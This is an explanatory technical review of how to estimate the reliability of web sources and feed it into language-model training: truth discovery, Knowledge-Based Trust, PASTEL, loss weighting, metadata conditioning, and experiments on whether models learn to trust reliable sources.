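The accuracies in this example were known, but in practice the program has to estimate them. Imagine three websites, Alpha, Beta and Gamma, that list ambulance fees, with ten possible wrong values for each fee. Alpha and Beta give the same fees for four countries, and Gamma gives different ones. For Japan, Alpha says that ambulances are free, Gamma gives a charge, and Beta says nothing. A majority vote on Japan would be a tie. The program breaks it as follows:

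1. It gives every site an accuracy of 0.8, the default that Dong and colleagues used.
2. It computes the probability of each fee. In the four other countries, the fee that Alpha and Beta share gets 97% and Gamma's gets 2%. In Japan, "free" and the charge get 45% each.
3. It sets each site's accuracy to the average probability of the fees it lists. This gives 0.87 for Alpha, 0.97 for Beta and 0.11 for Gamma.
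4. It computes the probabilities again with the new accuracies. "Free" rises to 86%, and the charge falls below 2%.

Repeating the last two steps usually stabilizes the estimates. The program uses no verified labels, but Alpha's agreement with Beta about other countries has affected the program's answer about Japan.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong and colleagues applied this method to much of the web. They wanted to measure a site's trustworthiness by how correct its facts were instead of by how popular it was. Programs called extractors read pages and turned sentences into triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). By July 2014, 16 extractors had produced 2.8 billion triples from more than two billion pages.

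Far more errors came from the extractors than from the pages. For example, an extractor might turn "A, the president of B" into the claim that A has the nationality of B, which is wrong when B is a company. If the program attributed such errors to the page, it would underestimate the reliability of accurate sites. The team therefore added a second layer to the model, which estimates whether a page states each triple.

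Their example has eight pages and five extractors. Four pages say that Obama's nationality is American, two say Kenyan, and two don't mention it. The extractors return "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, so counting their reports is useless. The model instead gives each extractor a weight for reporting a triple and another for leaving it out:

log(R/Q) if it reports the triple

log[(1 − R)/(1 − Q)] if it doesn't

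R is the probability that the extractor reports a triple that the page states, and Q is the probability that it reports one that the page doesn't state. On one of the Kenya pages, only a poor extractor returned "USA", which adds 0.4. Three better ones didn't, which together subtracts 9.8, so the program infers that the page doesn't state "USA". After doing this for all eight pages, it counts four for "USA" and two for "Kenya". With an accuracy of 0.6 for every page and ten false values, "USA" gets a probability of 99.5%.

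Another difficulty was that most pages contained few usable facts. The extractors found only one triple on each of more than a billion pages. The program could pool pages from the same website, first for one type of fact and then for all types, until it had at least five triples. About 119 million pages and 5.6 million of the 26 million websites in the data had at least five triples that the model considered correctly extracted. Just over half of the websites it could score had an estimated accuracy above 0.8.

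The team also tried replacing the default starting accuracy of 0.8 with an estimate from Freebase, a large database of facts. A site whose triples mostly matched Freebase started with a high accuracy. The table compares the results with Freebase's labels and simple checks for impossible triples, such as an athlete who weighs over 1,000 pounds. The last column measures how well a method ranks true triples above false ones, where 1 is perfect.

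| Model | Starting accuracies | Squared error (lower is better) | Area under the precision–recall curve (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Default | 0.131 | 0.454 |
| Two layers | Default | 0.105 | 0.439 |
| One layer | From Freebase | 0.063 | 0.630 |
| Two layers | From Freebase | 0.054 | 0.693 |

Using Freebase to set the starting accuracies roughly halved the error of both models. Adding the second layer helped much less, and without Freebase it didn't improve the ranking at all. But Freebase also provided the labels for true triples in the test, so part of the advantage from using it may be circular.

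*A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that 99% of the facts in Freebase were correct, but Freebase had no birthplace for 71% of the people it listed. Dong and colleagues counted a triple as false if Freebase had a different value for the same subject and predicate, and left it unlabelled if Freebase had no value. This rule labelled only 26% of the triples. Freebase presumably helped least with sites about subjects it barely covered.

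### The manual check and the comparison with PageRank

Nobody had verified the accuracy of millions of websites, so the team randomly chose 100 sites with an estimated accuracy above 0.9 and checked ten triples from each by hand. A site passed if at least nine of the ten were correct, at least nine were correctly extracted, at least nine were relevant to the site's main topics, and the facts weren't trivial. A site about Hindi films, for example, shouldn't get credit for repeatedly stating that the films are in Hindi.

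Of the 100 sites, 85 passed. Twelve failed because too many of their facts were trivial, two because the facts were off topic, and two because of extraction errors (one site failed for two of these reasons). These reasons explain all 15 failures, so apparently no site failed because its facts were wrong. This is good evidence that high-scoring sites usually have accurate facts, but much weaker evidence about low scores, because the team didn't do the same check on low-scoring sites.

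Only 20 of the 85 sites that passed had a PageRank above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance, depends on how many other pages link to the page and how important those pages are. Across 2,000 randomly chosen websites, PageRank and estimated accuracy were almost unrelated. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for estimated accuracy. Question-and-answer forums often had low estimated accuracy too. On one forum, someone answered that the actress Catherine Zeta-Jones was from New Zealand, but she was born in Wales.

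The 85 sites clearly show that a site can be accurate without being well linked. The evidence from the gossip sites is less conclusive because it only compares two scores, and nobody reports checking the sites' facts by hand. The score also covers only the simple facts that the extractors could read, so it might miss invented divorces on a gossip site that gets every actor's birthplace right.

### When agreement cannot settle the question

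If Beta had copied its ambulance fees from Alpha, only Alpha and Gamma would be independent sources, and they disagree about all five countries. The reports would be equally probable whether Alpha is always right and Gamma always wrong, or the reverse. The program would still give Alpha's fees in the first four countries a probability of 97%, because it counts Beta as an independent source.

Statisticians call a problem like this unidentifiable, which means different explanations fit the data equally well. More data of the same kind, such as a thousand more copies of Alpha's list, would only raise the program's confidence without showing which explanation is correct.

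On true-or-false questions, truth discovery has the same ambiguity as CCS and peer prediction, even when sources don't copy each other. Three sources that are right 80% of the time look the same as three that are wrong 80% of the time.

Programs that estimate reliability without knowing which claims are true usually assume that the majority is right more often than not. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses Dawid and Skene's model to find unreliable verdicts by language models, and chooses which group of labels to call correct by comparing them with the majority vote. This assumption is reasonable for most facts, but not for common misconceptions. If most sites repeat a misconception about Japanese ambulances, truth discovery may rate the sites that correct it as less reliable. A developer who used these ratings as training weights would then make the misconception more prominent.

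A program could instead try to detect copying. Shared mistakes are a useful clue, because two independent sites with an accuracy of 0.6 and ten possible false values would make the same mistake on only 1.6% of questions. But using this clue requires knowing which answers are mistakes, and agreement alone doesn't show copying because good sites also agree often. Comparing every pair of sites is another obstacle, since 5.6 million websites make about 16 trillion pairs, and Dong and colleagues left copy detection on that scale as an open problem. Even perfect copy detection would miss sources that repeat the same error for another reason, such as two newspapers that both trusted the same official.

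The other solution is to use a set of claims that somebody has verified independently of the sources. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process video and sound, did this with Dawid and Skene's model. Its annotators labelled what was visible or audible in video clips. *VGGSounder* held the labels on a small trusted set constant and used each annotator's mistakes on that set to make an initial estimate of their confusion matrix.

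Verifying claims that many websites make would be much cheaper than checking each site separately. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, checking ten claims on each of 5.6 million websites would cost $420 million. Verifying 10,000 widely repeated claims would cost $75,000, and each label would count for or against every site that took a position on the claim. But a site may be careful about well-known facts and careless about obscure ones.

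### Language models as readers and raters

Recent work uses language models to read the sources, so it doesn't need separate extractors. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) applies truth discovery to systems that look up documents before answering a question. If a document says that 5G networks cause COVID-19, the system might generate the question "What causes COVID-19?" and collect an answer from each source. It first weights all sources equally, takes a weighted vote on each question, re-estimates each source's reliability from the results, and repeats the process. It uses the final weights when answering users' questions.

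*Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to resolve conflicts between sources directly and compares them with voting and older truth-discovery methods. One of its test sets contains lists of authors from 894 sources on AbeBooks, an online bookshop. A book can have several authors, so two sources that give different names may both be right. Dong and colleagues assumed that each question has one true value, so their model would treat at least one of the names as a mistake.

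A developer could also ask a language model which sources to trust, but *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models responded very little to either a source's popularity or its reliability, and slightly more to popularity.

Language models can also serve as the raters. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's model to combine two language models' labels for code comments, with the starting values for Dawid and Skene's model set from 400 human labels. Outside information such as this is essential with only two raters. If they agree on 80% of items, one might be perfect and the other right 80% of the time, but their labels alone don't show which is which.

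Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a benchmark on accounting standards, points out that language models share training data and design, which breaks the independence assumption. It cites a proof that correlated errors can change which label is best, as the copied source did in the example with X and Y. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) proposes a truth-discovery method that accounts for this dependence between AI agents, which should make it better at discounting repeated votes.

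### Signals in the text itself

When few other sources discuss the same claim, a program can look at how a source writes. *Content-driven Trust Propagation Framework* (Vydiswaran, Zhai and Roth, 2011) took a step toward this by adding passages of evidence between sources and claims. Each passage has its own score, so a weak article from a trusted newspaper can count for less than a strong one from the same newspaper. To score a claim, the method multiplies each supporting passage's score by its source's score and averages the results.

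Nakashole and Mitchell (2014), in *Language-Aware Truth Assessment of Fact Candidates*, replaced most of the voting with a measure of objective language. They asked online workers whether news articles were trustworthy and, separately, whether they were objective. Of the articles that most workers found untrustworthy, 74% were also rated subjective, while 64% of the trustworthy ones were rated objective. The two ratings tended to go together, but this doesn't show that objective articles are more accurate, because nobody checked the facts.

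Their score for a claim includes the average objectivity of the documents that mention it, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of documents. A claim in 100 documents therefore gets twice the score of a claim in ten equally objective ones, even if 90 of the 100 are copies.

*Weakly supervised veracity classification with LLM-predicted credibility signals* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent system, PASTEL, which combines 19 signals that journalists and fact-checkers use. A version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters reads a news article and answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" to one question per signal, such as whether the article lacks evidence, insults people or has a clickbait title.

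A second program then combines the answers by weak supervision, which means training on many unreliable signals instead of verified labels. It estimates how much weight to give each signal from how the answers are distributed across articles, much as Dawid and Skene's model does for raters. It also allows for correlated signals. For example, an article that cites no experts often cites no documents either, so counting both in full would be what Leite and colleagues call "double voting". The method still relies on some outside judgment, because experts chose the signals and the researchers phrased each one so that "yes" counts against the article.

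The tests used four collections of news articles about politics and celebrities. The scores below are macro F1, which accounts for both missed articles and false alarms. A perfect method would score 1.

| Method | Trained on true-or-false labels? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Llama 2 directly whether the article is misinformation | No | 0.57 |
| Giving Llama 2 its own 19 answers and asking for a verdict | No | 0.62 |
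| PASTEL | No | 0.78 |
| The same 19 answers, with weights learned from labels | Yes | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa, a small model trained on labelled articles | Yes | 0.89 |

PASTEL did almost as well without labels as a method that learned its weights from them. It also handled new material better than RoBERTa. When Leite and colleagues trained both systems on one collection and tested them on another, PASTEL averaged about 0.75 and RoBERTa less than 0.5.

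But PASTEL missed about a third of the false articles, and these were nearly always the well-written ones. It had found sensationalism in 69% of the false articles it caught but only 3% of those it missed, and a lack of expert citations in 55% of those it caught but none of those it missed. PASTEL would probably miss a false article with a neutral tone and a few quotations.

*Detecting Misinformation with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals and Weak Supervision* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version with 18 signals, which showed this problem even more clearly. Its best variant was 99.3% accurate at separating pro-Kremlin disinformation from the articles that a fact-checking project had used to refute it. The other test used 804 articles about the war in Syria, which were labelled by comparing details such as dates and places with a record of events. The best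 accuracy there was 55.3%, while calling every article misinformation would have scored about 53%. The Syrian labels are uncertain, because a clustering program made the final decision. Still, the most likely explanation is that the signals can identify propaganda by its style, but not a wrong date in an ordinary news report.

### Learning the scores that raters give

A developer can also train a model to predict existing ratings of sources. *TRACE* (Chandra, El Filali and colleagues, 2026) does this to give a web text a reliability score from 0.1 to 1. The training labels start from three organisations' ratings of news outlets, weighted 40% for Media Bias/Fact Check, 35% for Ad Fontes Media and 25% for NewsGuard. Every article from an outlet gets the same initial score, such as 0.9 for the BBC.

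Most of the outlets had high ratings, so the team made less reliable examples by corrupting some of the text. They then multiplied the outlet's score by an estimate of how much information had survived:

| Change to the text | Multiplier | Label for a BBC article |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.90 |
| Random punctuation | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Words cut down to their stems | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Altered or deleted numbers | 0.50 | 0.45 |
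| Words replaced with their opposites | 0.40 | 0.36 |

These labels mix accuracy with readability. Reducing an article's words to their stems makes it unpleasant to read but leaves most of its facts intact, yet this lowers the label nearly as much as wrong numbers do.

For outlets it hadn't seen in training, the model's scores differed from the labels by 0.09 on average, but this doesn't measure whether the labels are right. Chandra and colleagues also tested it on four sets of fact-checked claims, where it was between 71% and 82% accurate, a few points better than the best alternative they list for each. So the scores are somewhat related to accuracy, although it is hard to judge how closely without knowing what share of the claims in each set were true. The training data has a more basic limitation. A false BBC report written in clean prose gets a label of 0.9, the same as a true one, so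 the model can't learn the difference.

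## How can source weights enter a training objective?

Suppose a developer has a reliability score, possibly flawed, for every source. To make the scores affect training, the developer can drop some documents and repeat others, multiply each document's loss by a weight, or leave the loss unchanged and show the model where each text came from.

Dropping, repeating and weighting texts by source all produce a source-weighted objective, in which a text's origin determines how much it counts. Metadata conditioning instead shows the model each text's origin and keeps unreliable text at full weight.

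### Repeated documents and weighted losses

Dropping or repeating text requires no change to the training program. For example, GPT-3's developers used a quality filter to drop web pages, and the Olmo 3 team included its best pages up to seven times. On average, a loss weight has the same effect as dropping or repeating text.

Suppose each document d in a set of N documents has a whole-number weight w_d, and the weights sum to W. Let g_d be the gradient of document d's loss, which determines how training adjusts each parameter.

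- With repetition, the training set contains w_d copies of document d, or W documents in all. A random draw picks d with probability w_d/W, so the average gradient is Σ w_d g_d / W.
- With loss weights, each document appears once and has a probability of 1/N, but the program multiplies its gradient by w_d. The average gradient is Σ w_d g_d / N.

The two averages differ only by the constant factor W/N, which is the average weight. Dividing every loss weight by W/N makes the two averages identical. Setting w_d = 0 drops document d.

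Repeating documents and weighting their losses produce the same updates only on average. With 900 documents of weight 1 and 100 of weight 20, repetition processes 2,900 documents, which takes nearly three times as much computation as processing each document once. Loss weights avoid the extra computation but make training noisier. If all the gradients are about the same size and the model is updated after every document, the average squared update is about 4.9 times as large as with repetition. Processing many documents per update reduces this noise.

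### The answer that a weighted loss favours

Take a single context, such as "Calling an ambulance in Japan...". Source s contributes nₛ texts with weight wₛ, and a share pₛ(y) of them continue with y. If the model gives y a probability of q(y), the weighted loss is

−Σₛ wₛ nₛ Σ_y pₛ(y) log q(y)

Now define the weighted average of the sources' completions as

p̄(y) = Σₛ wₛ nₛ pₛ(y) / Σₛ wₛ nₛ

The loss then equals the constant Σₛ wₛ nₛ times −Σ_y p̄(y) log q(y). This is the ordinary next-token loss with p̄ in place of the text frequencies, so it is lowest when q = p̄. Each source contributes to p̄ in proportion to its weight times its number of texts.

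Suppose 900 low-authority texts say the ambulance costs money and 100 high-authority texts correctly say it is free. Without weights, the best-fitting model gives the truth a probability of 100/1,000, or 10%. With a weight of 20 on the high-authority texts, it gives the truth 2,000/2,900, or 69%. But the formula doesn't depend on which texts are right. If the 900 low-authority texts were correct instead, the same weight would raise the probability of the false answer from 10% to 69%.

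| Weight on the 100 high-authority texts | Probability of the truth if they are right | Probability of the truth if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 98% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 9 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 69% | 31% |
| 81 | 90% | 10% |

A weight of 20 moves 59 percentage points of probability towards the answer in the high-authority texts. If those texts are right in a share a of their disagreements with other texts, the probability of the true answer changes by an average of 59 × (2a − 1) points, which is a gain only if a is more than half. A source's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much weight to give it, because a site could be right about 95% of what it covers, most of it undisputed, and still be wrong in most of its disagreements with other sites.

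### The limits of one weight per source

A health ministry might publish the correct ambulance fee and an outdated page about vaccines. A single weight for the ministry increases the influence of both on training, because it applies equally to the source's true and false claims.

The weight also has no effect on the best answer when only one source covers a subject, because wₛ and nₛ cancel out of p̄, leaving pₛ. It similarly has little effect when the model can recognise the source. In the earlier example, the best probability for the ambulance falsehood in a recognisable forum post is still 85%, whatever weight the official pages get. Source weights therefore matter most in neutral contexts. A user's plain question is usually neutral, which makes this limit less serious.

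Separate weights for each topic and period would help with the vaccine page. Weights for single sentences would help more, and Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested such weights in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. One of their objectives multiplies the loss on a sentence x by exp(R(x)/β), where R(x) is the sentence's score from an automatic scorer and β controls how much the score matters. If scores run from −1 to 0, a β of 0.33 makes the best sentence count about 20 times as much as the worst. However, the weights would track truth only if the scorer could judge truth, and a program that could do that reliably would already have solved the labelling problem.

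### Marking text as good or bad

Korbak and colleagues got better results from another objective, conditional training, which puts a marker meaning "good" before each sentence or line of code whose score reaches a threshold and a marker meaning "bad" before the rest. The model trains on all the marked text. When someone uses the model, the program starts the text with the "good" marker.

The experiments used models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.32 billion tokens, and three kinds of unwanted text: toxic language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. Text generated without a prompt had an average toxicity score of 0.0011 after conditional training, compared with 0.0141 after standard training. Filtering out low-scoring documents beat conditional training only on code formatting. Conditional training gave the best overall trade-off between limiting unwanted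 text and matching GPT-3's output, with similarity to GPT-3 used as a rough measure of general ability.

Another objective, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of every token in a low-scoring sentence. This may be reasonable for insults, but it would be a bad way to use source scores. If a poorly rated forum contained the statement that Paris is the capital of France, training would make the model less likely to say so.

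Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods first among undesirable web content, but none of their tasks tested truth. They used an automatic scorer for each task and graded the results with the same scorer. A developer who used outlet ratings both to train and to grade a model could end up with one that is good at sounding like a highly rated outlet. Korbak and colleagues also found that markers worked substantially better on single sentences than on whole documents, so source labels, which are coarser still, may work less well. Some text should probably stay unmarked. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) suggests that a model trained only on marked text handles unmarked text worse because it has never seen any.

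### Metadata conditioning in theory

Metadata conditioning replaces the "good" and "bad" markers with the source itself, usually its web address. Nobody has to score anything. The model now sees s as part of the context, so the loss splits into a separate sum for each source and is lowest when

q(y | s) = pₛ(y)

In the ambulance example, the best model gives "free" a probability of 100% after a high-authority site's address and 0% after a low-authority site's address. If a random sample of the training texts has no address, the probability without an address is still 10%. So in this idealised case, metadata conditioning doesn't change the default answer. To change it, the developer has to supply a trustworthy address with the user's question or apply source weights to the texts that have no address.

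The advantage is that the model still learns from unreliable text, including what the common misconceptions are. A model that has never read the false claim that Japanese ambulances charge a fee would be worse at recognising and correcting it.

The formula assumes that the model is large enough, and trains for long enough, to fit every source. Real models have limited capacity, and an address might help them use it well. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with biographies of invented people. One-eighth of the training tokens described the people in the test, with each fact appearing 100 times. The other seven-eighths was "junk" about 100 million other people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. The junk reduced the useful knowledge that models stored by a factor of up to 20. When a special token came before every useful biography, the reduction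 was only a factor of two.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to Wikipedia's web address at the start of each Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge. But the junk in their experiment was as true within the invented world as the useful biographies and never contradicted them; its facts only appeared too rarely to be learned. The experiment therefore shows that a source marker can affect how much a model remembers, but not which source's claims the model would reproduce when sources disagree.

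In another result, the junk repeated facts about only 1,000 people, and the models learned the useful biographies as well as they would have without junk, even with no special token. A popular misconception is also highly repetitive, so it probably doesn't crowd out unrelated facts. But it does compete with its own correction, which this experiment didn't test because the biographies contained no corrections.

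### Metadata conditioning on real web text

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their method, MeCo, puts the site's domain name before each document for the first 90% of training and counts the loss only on the document's own tokens. The last 10%, called the "cooldown", uses ordinary text without domain names. When tested without domain names, a model trained without the cooldown averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for a standard model and 56.7% for MeCo.

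The standard model needed 240 billion tokens to match what MeCo achieved with 160 billion. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a similar saving with full web addresses and no cooldown, leaving the address off 10% of texts throughout training. They couldn't reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because their data and test suite were different.

These savings were measured on tests of general performance, including common sense, sentence completion and physical reasoning. Gains on tests of factual knowledge are harder to establish. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after adding metadata, for models with 1.5 or 1.6 billion parameters. "Five examples" means the prompt contained five solved questions before the test question.

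| Metadata | Test prompt | Average of all benchmarks | MMLU (exam questions) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name, with cooldown (MeCo) | Five examples | 55.7 → 56.7 | 36.1 → 36.3 | 35.2 → 38.5 |
| Full web address | Five examples | 46.7 → 47.8 | 31.8 → 32.8 | Not tested |
| Full web address | No examples | 46.7 → 46.9 | 31.2 → 32.0 | Not tested |
| Detailed quality score | Five examples | 46.7 → 47.3 | 31.8 → 32.1 | Not tested |

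The rise of 3.3 points on TruthfulQA is the only direct evidence here about misconceptions, and it is weak. The benchmark has 817 questions, so sampling error alone is about 1.7 points on each score, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. The standard model also rose to 37.8% when it trained on more text of the same kind. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, MeCo made almost no difference. Fan and colleagues found a slightly bigger gain, but a control model trained with empty markers scored the same 32.0% when the prompt contained no examples.

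### How far the address works as a sign of reliability

Most of the general gain from metadata conditioning seems to come from grouping similar documents together. Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, so that every Wikipedia page, for example, began with the same nonsense, and the average score was still 56.7%. Short topic labels written by a language model gave 56.6%. If the gain came from teaching the model which sites to trust, real domain names should presumably have worked better than random strings. A model could still learn that the pages behind one random string are full of facts, but it wouldn't need the site's reputation to do so.

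Full addresses also help in a way unrelated to trust, because the end of an address often summarises the page and makes the next tokens easier to predict. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) call this a copying effect in *Beyond URLs*. They also tested scores for a page's educational value. Scores rounded to three levels didn't help, but scores with one decimal place saved about as much training text as addresses did. Giving the model both the score and the address added nothing by the end of training. Reliability scores shown to a model should probably be finer than a few broad categories like "high" and "low", although educational value isn't the same as accuracy.

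The address matters more when the developer also supplies one at the time of use. Gao and colleagues showed MeCo questions with no solved examples and put different addresses in front of them. The first two columns of results are for school science questions:

| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
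| 4chan, an anonymous message board | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster, a trivia website | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

This fits the theory that the address selects whose answers the model reproduces. It also fits the explanation that a trivia site, which contains many short questions with short answers, prepares the model for the format of the test. A made-up quiz site also worked. Separating the two explanations would require comparing two sites with the same format but different accuracy.

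Labels seem to do much less when a model hasn't trained with them. Adding suitable web addresses to the test questions raised MeCo's average by 0.5 points but the standard model's by 0.1. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) attached reliability labels to search results and told six already trained models to take the labels into account. On average, the models adopted 74.9% of the results labelled "high" and 70.3% of those labelled "low". Signs of credibility inside the text may also have little effect. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), changing how credible the people and institutions in training documents appeared had no strong effect on what models came to believe.

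### The cost with short questions

Showing the source during training can also make a model worse at inferring it. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Half of one model's training strings began with labels that identified the grammar, and another model saw no labels. Both then had to complete new, unlabeled strings.

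| Symbols in the prompt | Correct completions, trained without labels | Correct completions, trained with full labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 83% |

This is probably because a model that could often read the grammar directly had less need to learn to infer it from a few symbols. The same effect may also explain why Fan and colleagues found clear gains with five solved examples in the prompt and almost none without them.

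Metadata conditioning looks weakest on short prompts with few clues about what sort of source should answer, such as "Is an ambulance free in Japan?", unless the developer adds an address. But real language is far richer than these grammars, and later fine-tuning on questions and answers might remove the problem. Gao and colleagues didn't study how metadata conditioning interacts with later training stages.

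### Favouring authority, or penalising it

None of these methods determines which sources should get more weight. One policy is to favour recognised authorities, such as scientific journals, official statistics and reference works. Another is to penalise authorities whose claims outsiders cannot check.

Next-token training fits the words of a proof or a trial report without checking either. The title of a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *argument screens off authority*, refers to the idea that someone who fully understands an argument learns little more from knowing who made it. The discussion recommends relying on argument where possible, but it makes an exception for global warming, where there are so many observations that a person who tried to check them all would do worse than one who chose an authority to trust. This exception supports favouring authority in next-token training,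 which can almost never check the claims in its data.

Wright (2025), in *Bayesian Epistemology with Weighted Authority*, offers a formal version of this policy for scientific literature. The proposed system gives each claim a probability and updates it by Bayesian inference, based on whether others have replicated the result, how often people cite it, how credible its authors are and how old the evidence is. Working claim by claim avoids the problem of one weight per source, and replication is a check on accuracy. The other factors are more doubtful. Citations partly measure attention, and evidence about Marie Curie's date of birth doesn't become less reliable with age. Wright describes an architecture for reasoning over a structured network of claims, so somebody would still have to turn its probabilities into training weights. The paper includes formal proofs, which could show that the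 updates are consistent but not that citations deserve the weight they get. Its abstract mentions no experiment.

A developer can also favour authoritative sources after training, when a system looks up documents before it answers. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a reliability weight for its type of source. On 120 health documents, the share of suitable documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. They assumed that the system could identify low-credibility sources from their metadata, which is often difficult. Still, a developer can correct a bad retrieval weight in minutes, without the new training run that a bad training weight may require.

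The "Empirical Distrust" proposal by the technology writer Brian Roemmele follows the opposite policy. No controlled evaluation of it appears to have been published, so it has to be judged on its logic. The strongest argument for it is that favouring authority makes errors worst where they are hardest to discover. If a ministry reports a figure without releasing the data, outsiders can't check it for mistakes, but hundreds of sites will copy it anyway. In the ambulance example, reducing the weight of a mistaken authority to 0.2 would cut the error from 10% to about 2%.

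The same weight would cut a correct but unexplained official statement from 10% to 2%. Much accurate official text, such as a list of ambulance fees, gives no evidence because it doesn't need to. If the penalty applied only to authorities, it would favour anonymous posts that also give no evidence. Text can also look checkable without being accurate. The false articles that PASTEL missed all appeared to cite experts, so a penalty for missing citations would not have applied to them.

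A developer could combine the two policies by favouring journals that publish their data and penalising officials who don't. Where the policies conflict, the better choice depends on how often the authority is right when other sources disagree with it. In such disagreements, the authority could easily be right more than half the time about drug doses but less than half the time when a government describes its own failures.

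## Do models learn by themselves which sources to trust?

Someone has to judge how reliable authorities are before a developer can favour or penalise them. A model might learn part of this from its training text. If official pages usually fitted the rest of that text and forum posts usually didn't, the model might learn more from official pages, even though nobody had rated the sources.

Researchers have reported three different findings about models and reliable sources, and it is easy to confuse them:

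- A model can name reliable sources. If a user asks whether an encyclopedia or a fan-fiction site is more reliable, it picks the encyclopedia.
- A model can defer to reliable sources. If the prompt contains a page from each site and the pages disagree, its answer follows the encyclopedia.
- A model can learn more from reliable sources. If its training text contained both pages, it later answers as the encyclopedia does, with neither page in the prompt.

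Only learning more from reliable sources during training would improve the answers that a model gives from memory.

### Random tags in place of sources

Real sources have reputations, which makes it hard to tell what a model has learned about them in a particular experiment. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) avoided this problem by using random six-character strings, or tags, as sources.

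They took 4,000 famous people and wrote six questions about each, covering gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality. In most of the data, a meaningless alias such as "xyz" replaced the person's name. A "definition" linked the alias to a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag. The experiment then had two training stages and a test:

1. The team fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions and on questions with answers. For 1,000 people, the definitions had the reliable tag and the answers fitted them, so if xyz was Cleopatra, xyz had been a queen. For another 1,000, the definitions had the unreliable tag and the answers never fitted.
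2. They trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with 320 people for each tag and no questions. Only the tag gave any hint of whether a definition was true.
3. They asked the model about the new aliases and counted an answer as right if it fitted the definition. More right answers meant that the model had absorbed more of what the definitions said.

The model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. They describe the differences across 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases, as small but significant. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, its accuracy was lower overall, but the gap between the tags was substantially wider.

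The model's loss on the definitions was essentially the same for both tags, so it had learned to predict both kinds of text equally well. The only difference was how much it used their content to answer questions. The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded this difference.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider this the first unambiguous demonstration of implicit meta-learning from standard training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) also credits a 2023 paper by Berglund and colleagues with showing that models absorb more from reliable sources, and interprets the effect as a kind of inference in which the model hypothesizes that a source is reliable to explain why its statements fit other training text.

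In Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. The task may partly explain this growth, because a model can't detect that an answer contradicts "abc is Socrates" unless it has already learned some facts about Socrates. But the effect doesn't require prior knowledge, since a 70-million-parameter model trained from scratch on an artificial task about lists of numbers showed a weak version of it. The effect also appeared in some other language models and an image classifier, though the results for T5-3B, a model with a different design, were unclear.

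### Good records and unknown sources

Few real sources are always right or always wrong. In a variation of the experiment, the reliable tag was right for 95% of its people and the unreliable tag for 5%. The model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though the answers in its training data contradicted those false definitions and supported the true ones. Learned trust can therefore have the same fault as a single weight per source. A health ministry's good record would also give its outdated vaccine page more influence.

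In the second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used a tag that the model had never seen. When they asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable tag, and worst on those with the unreliable tag. On that test, at least, the model seems to have learned to discount a bad source more than to favour a good one. The researchers say they are unsure why. When they combined the two stages into one, the model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag than from those with the new one, as they had expected.

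If the two-stage result held for web text, a website that first appeared late in training might have more influence than one with a long record of accuracy. But the experiments used only small artificial datasets, so the order may not be the same in pretraining.

### Why a tag could change what a model learns

Suppose the program takes a small step of size η to reduce the loss on a definition with gradient g_D. To a first approximation, the loss on a related question with gradient g_Q changes by

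−η g_D · g_Q = −η |g_D| |g_Q| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, cos θ is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer to the question. If they are at right angles, the model learns to predict the words of the definition, but its answer hardly changes.

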